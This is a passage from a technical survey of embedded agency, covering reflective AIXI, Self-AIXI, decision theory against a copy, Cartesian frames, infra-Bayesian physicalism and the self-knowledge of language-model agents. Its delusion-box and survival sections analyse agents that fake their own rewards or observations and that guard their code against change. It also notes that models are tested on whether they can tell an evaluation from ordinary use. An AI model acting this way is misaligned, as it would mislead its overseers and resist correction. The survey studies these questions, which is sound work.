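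With this oracle, AIXI can have hypotheses about worlds that contain agents like itself. In *reflective AIXI*, both the agent and the programs in its mixture can consult the oracle, so the agent is no harder to compute than its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter point out that a computer could approximate reflective AIXI with a procedure that gives a provisional answer whenever it is stopped. Exact AIXI may be harder to compute than reflective AIXI.

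In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) extend the 2016 paper, which two of them co-wrote. They say the earlier paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem because it concentrated on players who do not know the game. Their class of strategies contains every computable strategy and an optimal strategy for every reasonable set of beliefs about the class. In a known game played repeatedly, players with such beliefs eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium.

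For unknown games, Wyeth and colleagues use *Thompson sampling*. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by the probability it currently assigns to each, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, then picks again. The agent therefore explores more than one that always takes the action with the highest expected reward. The probability that each player's strategy is close to the best available response approaches 1, even if the players do not initially know that anyone else is playing.

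Wyeth and colleagues also explain why the earlier impossibility theorems don't apply to their result. John Nachbar's theorem requires that, for every randomising strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that takes only actions the randising one might have taken. With the oracle, a strategy can go through a list of all programs and, at step t, do the opposite of what program t would do. The list includes every deterministic strategy in the class, so this strategy is certain to differ from each of them at some step.

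Dean Foster and Peyton Young's theorem concerns games such as matching pennies, with a tiny random amount added to each reward. Heads and tails then almost never have exactly equal value, so a rational player has no reason to randomise, and a player who does not randomise is open to exploitation. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class cannot include arbitrary real-number changes to the rewards. The oracle also decides what probabilities to assign when a program might never finish, which influences the players' beliefs enough to make the values of heads and tails exactly equal. This answer is valid for their class, but it relies on a much finer balance than players with noisy rewards could be expected to maintain.

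Wyeth and colleagues also assume that all players use the same oracle. They find this hard to justify for people who merely meet in a game, but perhaps reasonable for people who share a culture. The assumption is easier to defend for an agent predicting itself, because the agent can use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment.

### Agents unsure of their own policy

A self-model could help an agent with limited computing power manage its own hardware. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) proposes a framework for self-modelling agents that, unlike AIXItl, could judge the value of extra computing resources. Hibbard also wants these agents to be able to stop others from predicting them, which would be useful in a game such as matching pennies, and to keep their goals consistent with their design. He restricts his definitions to finite sets because he takes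 our universe to be finite.

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses a self-model in place of long-range planning. It has one mixture of possible environments and another, its self-model, of policies it might be following. For each available action, it predicts the total reward if it takes that action and then behaves as its self-model predicts. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward. AIXI, by contrast, assumes that all its later choices will be the best available.

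Suppose that every day an agent can take one point immediately or wait. If it waits, it chooses between a button worth three points and a button worth nothing. Suppose also that it counts only the current day's points. AIXI waits, because it plans to press the three-point button. If Self-AIXI predicts that it would press that button with probability q, it values waiting at 3q points, so it waits only if q is above one third.

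If q starts at 0.5, the agent waits, presses the better button and observes that it did. It then raises q in its self-model, which makes waiting look better still the next day. As the agent learns to expect good choices from itself, its one-step decisions can come to match those of a long plan. But if q starts at 0.2, the agent takes the single point every day and never reaches the buttons. It will keep underestimating itself unless it learns about its behaviour from similar choices elsewhere.

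Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's under certain assumptions. One assumption is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among those it considers possible, but they did not construct a class of policies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues constructed such a class using reflective oracles. Another assumption concerns the agent's behaviour in situations that its policy would not lead to, like the two buttons in the example. According to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody has shown that any combination of policies and environments satisfies this second assumption.

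### Universes that contain the agent

Self-AIXI learns about its policy only from its actions and about its environment only from its percepts. The *embedded Bayesian agents* of Meulemans and colleagues instead consider possible *universes*, each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. A universe may also contain other agents that are forming beliefs about the first agent.

After a history h, the agent chooses an action a, and the weight w of each universe λ becomes

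$$w(\lambda\mid h,a)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)}$$

Here λ(a | h) is the probability that universe λ assigned to the action, and ρ(a | h) is the average of this probability over all universes, weighted by the agent's current beliefs. Universes that assigned the action a higher probability than this average gain weight, so the agent's own action becomes evidence about the world, as it was for joint AIXI. When the next percept arrives, the agent updates the weights again in the same way.

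Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the true universe has positive initial weight, the agent's predictions of both actions and percepts converge to the true probabilities. The expected total error, measured in bits, never exceeds the negative logarithm of that initial weight.

Joint hypotheses can give a lower error limit when agents resemble each other. Suppose describing an agent's program takes 100 bits, and the rest of its world is another agent running the same program. A joint hypothesis can describe the program once and add perhaps 10 bits for "the other agent is a copy". If each bit halves the hypothesis's weight, the error limit is 110 bits. Self-AIXI describes the program separately in each of its mixtures, so its limit is about 200 bits. Meulemans and colleagues caution that these are only upper limits, and that the agent with the lower limit need not make smaller errors. An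 agent that uses joint hypotheses may also learn more slowly in worlds where the agents are less alike than it expected.

The condition for convergence is unusually hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent. If a designer changes the initial weights, the agent may act differently, which would change the true universe. To deal with this, Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to hypotheses about whole universes. They also define an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, and prove that it exists. This predictor can reason about universes whose agents use the same predictor.

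### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Meulemans and colleagues apply their theory to a single round of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent has conclusive proof that its opponent runs the same program. Suppose instead that the agent thinks the opponent is a copy with probability 0.8 and otherwise chooses independently, and that every player, including itself, is equally likely to cooperate or defect. There are four kinds of universe, one for each pair of actions.

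| Agent's choice | Opponent's choice | Initial probability | If the agent cooperates | If the agent defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Defect | Defect | 0.45 | 0 | 0.90 |

The agent expects the opponent to match its choice with probability 0.9, whichever choice it makes. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the expected value of cooperating is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points. The expected value of defecting is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 points, so the agent cooperates.

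For a general probability p that the opponent matches the agent's choice, cooperation is better if

$$3p>p+5(1-p)$$

which is true when p is greater than 5/7, or about 0.71. The threshold depends on the payoffs. With the values that Meulemans and colleagues use, which are 3, 2, 1 and 0, it is 3/4.

In each of the four universes, the opponent's choice is fixed regardless of what the agent does. The agent treats its own choice only as evidence about which universe it is in, not as something that affects the opponent. Meulemans and colleagues write that such agents act as if their actions determined which universe they live in.

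### The causal objection

According to *causal decision theory*, an agent should judge an action only by what the action brings about. Causal decision theorists note that the opponent has either cooperated or defected, and nothing the agent does can change this. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability c. The agent can then expect 3c points from cooperating and 5c + (1 − c), or 1 + 4c, from defecting, so defecting is better by 1 + c points whatever c is. On this view, an agent that cooperates is trying to give itself good news when it should be trying to get more points.

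The objection is especially convincing when the evidence concerns a fault. A rover controlled by Joint AIXI might drive partly because driving would be evidence that its motor was sound, but driving does not repair a weak motor.

Meulemans and colleagues reply that links between similar agents are real. Two AI systems may be versions of one underlying model, and separate designers may arrive at similar solutions to the same problem. An agent that ignores these links will predict other agents less accurately. Meulemans and colleagues also argue for using evidential reasoning to make decisions, because it allows forms of cooperation that causal reasoning does not and because it suits present AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent the effect of forcing an action to happen.

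A causal decision theorist can accept most of this. Two copies get 3 points each if both reason evidentially and 1 each if both reason causally, so reasoning evidentially may be an advantage among copies of oneself. But this does not refute the claim that an agent whose opponent has already chosen would gain by defecting. The evidential theorist replies that exact copies cannot end up with only one of them defecting, so the 5 points for that outcome should not count. Better predictions cannot settle this disagreement, which is about whether an agent should consider outcomes that its own nature rules out.

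Including an agent in its own world model does not imply that it should cooperate. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents are also part of their worlds, but they use causal decision theory, so both would defect in this game.

Evidential reasoning also has difficulty with actions that the agent has learned it will not take. If the agent were certain that it would cooperate, it could not calculate what would follow from defecting, because it would have to divide by zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require it to give every possible history some probability. But its prediction may then depend on very unlikely universes. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.998 to universes in which both players cooperate, and 0.002 to universes in which it defects. If the opponent cooperates in three quarters of the universes in which the agent defects, defecting has an expected value of 4 points, and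 the agent will defect. If the opponent cooperates in only one quarter of them, the value is 2 points, and the agent will cooperate. An agent that always cooperates gets no direct evidence about which fraction is right, just as the three-state controller got none about the effect of a third hold.

### Actions without the machine

A self-model of this kind predicts a stream of actions, and many machines can produce the same stream. One might store its beliefs on a single chip and another on three chips that vote. If both would always act the same way and receive the same percepts, the agent could not learn from experience which one it is. Rosas and colleagues described the same limit for environments. A universe in the mixture may describe the chips in detail, but the agent learns about them only if they affect its actions or percepts.

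Some hardware faults affect which plan is best. Suppose a rover can take a short route through a radiation belt, which earns it one extra point but randomizes its choices for the next ten steps. At each of these steps, one action is worth a point and the other nothing. The rover will then choose correctly about half the time, so it can expect 6 points from the short route and 10 from a longer, safe one.

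Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of agent that would treat this choice differently. One plans its entire future, assuming that it will follow the best policy throughout. Like AIXI, it ignores its self-model when it plans, so it values the short route at 11 points and takes it. The other plans only one or a few steps ahead and, like Self-AIXI, uses its self-model to predict what it will do after that. If its self-model predicts scrambled actions after radiation, it values the short route at 6 points and avoids it. It could learn to predict them from an earlier burst that it survived, without knowing which part of the processor failed, as long as its records include the actions it actually took.

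This approach still does not account for the effects of the agent's own calculations. An embedded Bayesian agent could consider universes in which its thinking destroys the prizes in Soares's *Heating Up* game, but like AIXI, it cannot decide to think less.

All the universal versions of these agents assume unlimited computing power. A computer can approximate a limit-computable oracle, but with no guarantee of a useful answer by any particular time. Wyeth and Hutter call this the main limitation of reflective AIXI, and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself. An agent whose calculations take no time would gain nothing from a faster processor, so the theory gives a real robot no way to decide how much to pay for one.

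## Three frameworks without a fixed boundary between agent and world

Self-AIXI and the embedded Bayesian agents learn to predict their own actions, but a designer still lists those actions in advance and separates them from the percepts. Three other proposals do without this fixed division. In Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's proposal, the environment computes the agent. Cartesian frames treat the boundary as one of many ways to divide the same set of possible worlds. Infra-Bayesian physicalism starts from hypotheses that need not mention an agent, then locates the agent in the world.

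### Code and memory inside the environment

Orseau and Ring made AIXI part of its environment in stages. In 2011 they let the environment read the agent's code and let the agent rewrite it. Such an agent could turn itself into a program that no longer pursued its goal, so they called it mortal. They then let the environment rewrite the code too.

Their *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012) deals with an agent whose memory the environment can alter. They found that in some environments only a policy that makes truly random choices is optimal, and that even an agent with infinite computing power has difficulty getting any guarantee that its memories are trustworthy. A faster processor would not have solved this problem for the rover with the altered memory cell.

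### The delusion box

An agent in the real world can also interfere with its own sensors. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, represent this with a *delusion box* that sits between the environment and the agent. At each step the agent sends an action to the environment and a program to the box. The box runs the program on the environment's output, and the agent observes the result. If the environment's output is oᵉ and the program is d, the agent observes

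$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t)$$

At first the box passes everything on unchanged. The agent does not know in advance that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to consider this likely. They then ask which of four agents would use the box. All four plan as AIXI does but have different goals.

A *reinforcement-learning agent* maximises its reward, which is a number between 0 and 1 in each observation. It can program the box to replace that number with 1. Let p be its probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it does not use it. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), because the reward cannot exceed 1 even if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

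$$p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With an average reward of 0.5, this happens when p reaches two thirds.

A *goal-seeking agent* gets its utility once, when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose it would take ten steps to reach the goal honestly, but three false observations from the box would satisfy its definition of success. Using the box is worth at least p/2³, where p is the probability the agent assigns to the box existing. The honest route is worth at most 1/2¹⁰, so the agent will use the box if p is greater than 1/128.

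A *prediction-seeking agent* earns a point for each observation it predicts correctly. It programs the box to output an easily predicted sequence, since the real environment might surprise it. A *knowledge-seeking agent* tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. The observations it fabricates with the box give it no information about the real environment, so Ring and Orseau expect it not to use the box consistently.

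Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement learner's behaviour with drug use, but note that this agent can go on reasoning and observing because it needs to change only the reward part of its observation. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, so they no longer observe the world. Ring and Orseau argue for these results informally and call them "statements" rather than theorems.

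Each of these agents could have an accurate self-model. The reinforcement learner may know that it programmed the box to show a reward of 1. A better self-model would not change its behaviour, because its goal depends only on the number it observes.

Hibbard's remedy is to give the agent a *model-based utility function*, so that it infers the state of the world from its observations and values that state instead of the observations. Hibbard argues that this avoids self-delusion. A robot that wants a clean room would gain nothing by feeding itself pictures of a clean room, provided it knew where the pictures came from. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* concedes that the agent needs an accurate model of its environment, but argues that an agent without one will fail in simpler ways, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves.

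### Survival

In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code as well. They consider a reinforcement learner with a delusion box. The environment can turn the learner into a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action and makes the box output zero. As long as the original program is intact, it can use the box to give itself a reward of 1 at every step. Its best strategy is therefore the same as that of a *survival agent*, whose only goal is to keep its original code.

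The prediction-seeking agent needs to know what is happening in the world to protect its code, but each time it observes the world, it may make a wrong prediction. The knowledge-seeking agent also needs to protect its code, because without it the agent would be too simple to investigate anything, but it needs to do more than survive to succeed.

A survival agent may stop learning about itself and its surroundings. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's code for one step and then restores it whenever the agent takes action 0. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes action 0 again, so it will not find out if the danger later disappears.

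In all these cases, the environment stores the agent's code, but a separate machine runs it. Because that machine is infinitely fast, the agent never runs out of time, although it can lose its program.

### An agent that the environment computes

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) drops the assumption that an agent runs on a machine separate from its environment. It starts from two earlier definitions of intelligence. Shane Legg scored an agent by its total reward in all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI has the highest score, but a computer running it would never produce its first action. Stuart Russell instead defined intelligence as *bounded optimality*, which means running the best program possible on a given machine in the time available.

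Orseau and Ring first define the best self-modifying program within fixed limits on time and memory. They then make the agent *space-embedded*. At each step, its current program proposes a next program, and the environment returns the program that will run. The environment may accept the proposal, change it or replace it. It can also write observations directly into the agent's memory, so the agent no longer needs a separate input channel.

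Unlike AIXI, a space-embedded agent can, in principle, predict that engineers will give it a new sensor or more efficient code. But the environment's access to the agent also lets it treat different agents differently. For every agent, there is an environment that never rewards that agent and always gives every other agent the maximum reward. So no reinforcement learner can do as well as every other learner in all environments, even in the long run.

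In the last step the agent becomes *space-time-embedded*, and the environment does all its computing. Let π₁ be the string of bits that the designers write at the start, and π_t the contents of the agent's part of the world at step t. The value of a history is

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

Here ρ gives the probability of each possible next string, u is the utility of the history so far, and γ_t is the weight of step t. The best agent is the initial string with the highest value, among those no longer than a limit that the designers set:

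$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1)$$

Unlike AIXI's formula, this one only averages and does not maximize over actions, because after the first step the agent's actions are part of the environment's behaviour. The only choice is the designers' choice of π₁, and Orseau and Ring point out that the designers are part of the environment too.

This formula can handle Soares's *Heating Up* game, in which the heat of a long calculation may destroy the ten prizes in a box. Suppose the designers have three programs, and we ignore the weights for time. The first takes one prize and stops, so it is worth 1. The second cracks the box at full speed, which leaves the prizes intact only 5 per cent of the time, so it is worth 0.5. The third pauses regularly to let its processor cool, which raises the chance to 80 per cent, so it is worth 8. The formula selects the third program because ρ describes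 what happens when the world runs each one, including the heat.

Orseau and Ring's formula also avoids a regress. An agent that tried to work out all the effects of its own computing would have to include the effects of working them out. The formula scores each program from outside, so it does not require the program to do this. The best program may model itself in detail, in outline or not at all, depending on its environment. Their definition of an agent therefore does not include a self-model.

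### Where the agent went

Orseau and Ring illustrate the theory with a square of cells in the Game of Life. The designers choose the initial state of the cells inside the square, and the cells outside can start in any state. Part of the square contains a pattern called the agent's "heart", and the utility is 1 as long as the heart survives. Gliders from outside may destroy it. The best initial pattern is the one whose heart is expected to last longest. If the square is large enough, that pattern may have to learn about its surroundings and react to them.

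The agent's heart can drift out of the square, and the boundary between agent and environment may blur after the first few ticks. From then on, π_t only describes the part of the world that the utility function evaluates, which can be the entire grid if, for example, the aim is to have as many black cells as possible. An embedded agent faces a POMDP if its inputs capture everything that reaches its memory, but Orseau and Ring's definition does not require this or any other fixed interface.

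Wyeth and Hutter think the final model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but it assumes so little that they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence. For the three programs in the *Heating Up* game, for example, somebody had to supply the chances of 5 and 80 per cent, and the formula gives no method for finding them or for searching for a better program.

Orseau and Ring anticipate part of this criticism. They accept that their model may be a step backwards for AI systems with narrow tasks, because it hides the exchange of actions and observations and so makes the agent's behaviour harder to reason about. They also write that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", the universe we live in. They defend the model as a description of the problem facing designers of general AI, whose machines will be mortal and will have to run on the world's resources.

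One way to make the model more useful is to add assumptions about how the agent reasons. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) uses a similar model but studies agents that approve a change to themselves only after finding a suitable proof. If the agent's method of reasoning is too strong, it becomes inconsistent and the agent may approve obviously bad changes, while if it is too weak, the agent cannot approve even obviously good ones.

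### A boundary that can move

Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, instead kept the boundary between agent and environment but allowed it to move. He proposed the idea in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), and *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) developed it as a calculus of what agents can do, alone or together.

A *Cartesian frame* consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that maps each pair of options to a possible world. An option can be a single act or a policy for a whole year. The definition does not include inputs, outputs or time, and it does not require the agent to be a persistent object. Garrabrant tries to derive these ideas from the pattern of worlds that result from the pairs.

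We can write a small frame as a table. Suppose a robot checks its battery at noon and then either docks at its charging station or stays out. The environment has two options, a low battery and a charged one. The robot has four: always dock, always stay out, dock only if the battery is low, or dock only if it is charged.

| Robot's option | Battery low at noon | Battery charged at noon |
|---|---|---|
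| Always dock | Low, docked | Charged, docked |
| Never dock | Low, out | Charged, out |
| Dock only if low | Low, docked | Charged, out |
| Dock only if charged | Low, out | Charged, docked |

A fact is *controllable* if the agent has one option that makes it true whatever the environment does, and another that makes it false whatever the environment does. The robot controls whether it docks, because "docked" is true in every world in the first row and false in every world in the second. It does not control whether the battery is low at noon, because every row contains one world where it is low and one where it is not.

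The robot also controls whether its docking matches a low battery, since the third row guarantees a match and the fourth guarantees a mismatch. We would normally call docking the robot's basic action and the match a consequence of a more complicated policy. Both facts have the same status in the frame, and Garrabrant does not want to favour either description.

A fact S is *observable* if the agent can make any of its choices depend on it. More exactly, for every two options a₀ and a₁, the agent must have an option that gives the same world as a₀ whenever S is true in the resulting world, and the same world as a₁ whenever S is false. The battery's charge is observable because the table contains a suitable row for every pair of options. For example, the third row gives the same world as "always dock" when the battery is low and the same world as "never dock" when it is charged.

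If we delete the last two rows, the robot can still dock or stay out, but it no longer observes its battery. Even if it has a working voltage sensor, the definition does not count the reading as an observation unless one of the robot's options uses it.

### Why an agent cannot observe what it controls

Garrabrant proves that no fact is both observable and controllable if the environment has at least one option. In the table, suppose the robot could observe whether it docks. It would then need an option that gives the same world as "never dock" if it docks, and the same world as "always dock" if it stays out. But the robot stays out under "never dock" and docks under "always dock", so either case is a contradiction and no such option can exist. The same contradiction arises with the program that does the opposite of whatever anyone predicts about it.

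The proof also gives a quick test for ruling out observability. If a fact is observable, every column must contain only worlds where it is true or only worlds where it is false, so the agent's choice does not affect it. A fact can pass this test without being observable. In the table with two rows, each column has a fixed battery charge, but the robot cannot base its choice on that charge.

Extreme cases give odd results. An agent with only one option controls nothing but observes everything, because it can follow every instruction of the form "if S, do this, otherwise do that" by taking that option. An agent whose environment has only one option can control a great deal, but observes nothing except facts that are certainly true or certainly false.

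Garrabrant gives another odd case, in which a meteor strikes before the agent exists. We can add a similar case to the robot's table as a third column, for a day when somebody scraps the robot in the morning. All four rows lead to the same world in that column. The robot no longer controls whether it docks, because no row guarantees docking. Yet by the definition it observes whether somebody has scrapped it, because its choice makes no difference if they have. Garrabrant restores the control the robot has while it exists by *assuming* that the third column does not occur.

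### Moving part of the robot outside

The theorem means that a self-modelling agent cannot treat its present choice as something it observes, though it can observe its earlier choices, but only after we redefine the frame.

Suppose the robot also decides each morning, before checking its battery, whether to turn on its headlamp. A frame for the whole day has eight options, since there are two lamp choices and four docking rules. In this frame the robot controls the lamp but does not observe the battery, because no option makes the lamp depend on a reading the robot will only get at noon.

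We can now *externalise* the morning's choice, which means moving it from the agent into the environment. This leaves only the robot at noon as the agent. The environment has four options, one for each combination of lamp and battery. Each of the agent's options specifies whether to dock in each of these four cases, so the agent has 2⁴ = 16 options. It observes both the lamp and the battery but controls only the docking. The robot and its day are unchanged, but the lamp's state is now part of the environment instead of a choice the agent makes.

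Garrabrant sees this as a possible source of an arrow of time, because the facts an agent observes seem to come before the facts it controls. For example, the robot observes its battery charge at noon and, by docking, can affect the charge at one o'clock.

The opposite operation, *internalising*, moves part of the environment into the agent. An engineer who counts the charging circuit as part of the robot might describe the battery's charge as something the robot controls, in which case the charge would not be observable. Whether a fact about hardware belongs to the agent's self or its surroundings therefore depends on the frame, and two engineers can use different frames for the same machine without contradicting each other.

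### What a frame takes for granted

Garrabrant starts by assuming that the agent can freely choose among its options. In a deterministic world such as the Game of Life, the starting pattern fixes everything that happens, so a strictly accurate frame for a known starting pattern would have one row and one column. Whoever builds the frame has to decide which other rows to include. Demski and Garrabrant had already raised this problem for Emmy. Cartesian frames do not solve it, because they take her options as given.

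Garrabrant replies that he means frames to add a first-person view, with choices and uncertainty, to a third-person list of possible worlds, not to describe physics. The boundary is then a high-level approximation with known limits. He also says the theory is about what agents could do, and that facts about what they actually do may be added later.

Garrabrant accepts that what an agent can observe also depends on how much detail the frame's worlds contain. The robot with only the first two rows cannot act on its battery reading. If we describe worlds by the battery alone and leave out whether the robot docks, its two rows become identical. By the definition, the robot now observes its battery, although nothing about the robot has changed.

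The theory is less useful for a robot with unreliable sensors. The rover with the weak motor can make its behaviour depend on the camera's report but not on the motor itself, so it observes the report but not the motor. A frame has no probabilities, so it can't represent the rover's learned belief of 0.845 that its motor is weak, and it has no rule for updating that belief after the next report.

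### Hypotheses about physics and programs

Vanessa Kosoy presented infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) as a formal theory of naturalized induction, and it includes learning. Wyeth and Hutter count it among the more extreme departures from AIXI's framework.

Bensinger wanted a bridge between the physical world and the agent's experiences. Adding one makes a hypothesis longer, so an agent that prefers short hypotheses needs more evidence to accept it. Kosoy's hypotheses describe the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs together, without a bridge. An agent may be unsure what a long program will print, just as it may be unsure whether a motor works, and a hypothesis can link the program's output to whether the motor works.

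An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges a policy by the worst expected result in the set. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a definite probability to every event it covers, but an infra-Bayesian one can include a definite claim about the rover's motor and none about the weather. This eases the grain of truth problem, because a hypothesis can be correct without describing the entire world.

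### Which programs the world runs

To find the agent in such a hypothesis, Kosoy uses an operation called the *bridge transform*. It takes a joint hypothesis about physics and programs and identifies the programs whose outputs have affected the physical world. Roughly, it tests whether a program's output could have been different while the physical world stayed the same. If the hypothesis rules this out, the world must be running the program.

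Suppose a program P prints either 0 or 1, the agent does not know which, and the physical world consists of one lamp.

| Hypothesis | Combinations it allows | Change P's output but not the lamp | Does the world run P? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp is on exactly when P prints 1 | 0 and off, 1 and on | Always forbidden | Yes |
| The lamp is on whatever P prints | 0 and on, 1 and on | Always allowed | Not necessarily |

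Under the first hypothesis, anyone who looks at the lamp can read off P's output, whether a silicon chip or a mechanical calculator computed it. Under the second, the lamp gives no information about P.

The test works only if the agent treats both outputs as possible. If a hypothesis fixed P's output as 1 from the start, any change to the output would give a forbidden combination, so even a lamp that was always on would seem to be running P.

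### The agent as a program that runs

An agent that knows its own source code can apply the same test to itself. Its code has a definite next output for each possible history of observations and actions. The bridge transform identifies the histories for which the world depends on that output.

Suppose a rover's wheels turn after two no-movement reports only if its code outputs "drive" for that history. Because the wheels' motion depends on the code's output, the world runs the agent on that history. If a second rover runs the same code on the same history, the world runs the agent there too. The agent does not have to decide which rover it is. Its choice of output applies to both, so it would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy with the same history.

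An agent of this kind can represent its own destruction without a special symbol for death. Once an anvil has crushed the only computer running its code, nothing in the physical world depends on what the code would have output for later histories. The agent can also have goals about what happens after its destruction, because its goals concern the computations the world runs and their outputs rather than a stream of rewards. For the same reason, it would not automatically gain anything from a delusion box, which changes its observations but not necessarily the things it cares about.

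The resulting self-model describes a program, not a particular machine. The chip, memory and wheels are ordinary parts of the physical hypothesis, and they belong to the agent only in that they carry out its code. If radiation changes the number in the rover's memory cell, the machine may no longer be running the agent's code on the rover's true history. An agent could predict such an event and plan around it, but the theory does not make the damaged machine reason reliably.

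### The monotonicity problem

Kosoy's theory has an awkward consequence for what an agent can want, because the bridge transform can show that a program must be running but never that it isn't. In the second row of the table, for example, the transform leaves open whether P runs.

Suppose P runs on a machine that the agent can unplug, and the agent wants P not to run, so it assigns a loss of 1 if P runs and 0 otherwise. The agent judges each policy by its worst case. If it leaves the machine plugged in, P certainly runs and the loss is 1. If it unplugs the machine, P need not run, but in the worst case P runs anyway and the loss is again 1. The agent therefore has no reason to unplug the machine.

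An agent that wants P to run does not have this problem. If its loss is 0 when P runs and 1 when it does not, its worst-case loss is 0 with the machine plugged in and 1 with it unplugged, so it leaves the machine plugged in.

Kosoy therefore requires the loss function to be *monotone*, meaning that the loss never increases merely because the world runs more programs. This is hard to reconcile with ordinary human values. If P simulates a person in constant pain, most people would prefer that nobody run it. An agent with a monotone loss function can prefer a happy simulated life to a painful one, but it cannot prefer no life to the painful one.

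The restriction is a problem for designers who want an agent to share human preferences about suffering, though it may be harmless for an agent that only has to bring about certain computations. Marcus Ogren later proposed a revised version, non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism (2025), which aims to remove the restriction.

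## Language-model agents and what they know of themselves

Kosoy's ideal agent knows its own source code and infers where in the world that code is running. The AI agents now in everyday use are language models connected to tools. They do not normally receive their own code as an input, so they have to learn about themselves in other ways.

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. A program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers turn the model into an agent by letting some of its output operate tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and adding the results to the text. In POMDP terms, the observations are users' messages and tool outputs, the actions are the tokens, and the policy is the network together with the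 rule for picking tokens. The agent's memory is the text so far, called the *context*.

### Four sources of self-knowledge

A language-model agent can get information about itself from its training documents, its prompt, tools that examine a machine, and its network's internal activity.

Training documents describe AI systems that existed when the documents were written. *Taken out of context* (2023) points out that these documents may include transcripts of people testing what models know about themselves. But they cannot include the current temperature of the processor running the model. The developer's prompt at the start of the context can describe the present deployment, including the date and the type of machine, but it may be wrong or out of date.

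Tools can let an agent read the current state of a machine and see the effects of its own actions, for example when it saves a file and then opens it to check the contents.

The internal activity consists of *activations*, lists of numbers that the network computes for each token. The network has many layers, and each adds its results to a running total, the *residual stream*, which it passes to the next. Later layers can therefore use what earlier layers computed, which may affect the model's statements about itself. The activations do not record which chip computed them, so a hardware fault could show up in them only if it changed the numbers.

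| Source | What it can reveal about hardware | What it can reveal about effects |
|---|---|---|
| Training documents | How such systems are usually built | What such actions usually do |
| Prompt | What the developer wrote about the machine | What the developer expected |
| Tools | The present state of any machine they can read | The result of an action, if the agent checks |
| Internal activity | Faults that change the network's calculations | Only what the network computes from its context |

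A tool's report is one more observation, and it may be wrong. Suppose 2 per cent of disks are failing, and a monitoring program reports a failure for 90 per cent of the failing disks and 5 per cent of the sound ones. If an agent checks a disk and the program reports a failure, the probability that the disk is failing is only 27 per cent. Asking again adds nothing if the program repeats a stored reading. Writing data to the disk and reading it back could help, because that would provide new evidence.

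The report may also be correct but describe the wrong machine. An agent's commands often run on a different computer from its neural network, so when it checks the processor's temperature, it may get a reading from a processor that plays no part in choosing its tokens.

### Which kind of system, and which copy

In 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what language models know about themselves and their circumstances. The survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) reports that it has over 13,000 questions in seven task categories. Some test whether a model can identify itself or state when its training data end. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) reports that the best models did better than chance but much worse than the human baselines. Models trained to interact with people did better than those that were not. Researchers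 also test whether models can tell an evaluation from ordinary use.

A model can give its own name correctly because its training included the name. Ward distinguishes this from knowing that a fact applies to oneself. The philosopher John Perry described seeing a trail of sugar in a shop and then realising that he was the shopper making the mess. Similarly, an AI system might know that certain systems should send their users regular updates, but not send any because it does not know it is one of them.

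In another task in the dataset, the model must say how many tokens it uses to represent part of its input. Ward notes that training data are unlikely to contain the answer. But the answer is the same for every copy of the model on every computer, so a correct answer shows knowledge of the program rather than of the particular machine running it.

The *temperature* setting, by contrast, can differ from one copy to the next. At a low temperature, the program nearly always picks the likeliest token, and at a high one it picks unlikely tokens more often. The program applies this setting after the network has computed its probabilities, so the network can only infer the temperature from tokens already in the text. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asks models to judge whether they wrote a sentence at a high or low temperature, and compares their accuracy with that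 of other models that see the same prompt and sentence. A model might have an advantage in judging its own sentence, because it can compare the chosen tokens with the probabilities it gave them. But a correct answer alone doesn't show that advantage, because any reader can guess that an odd sentence was written at a high temperature.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

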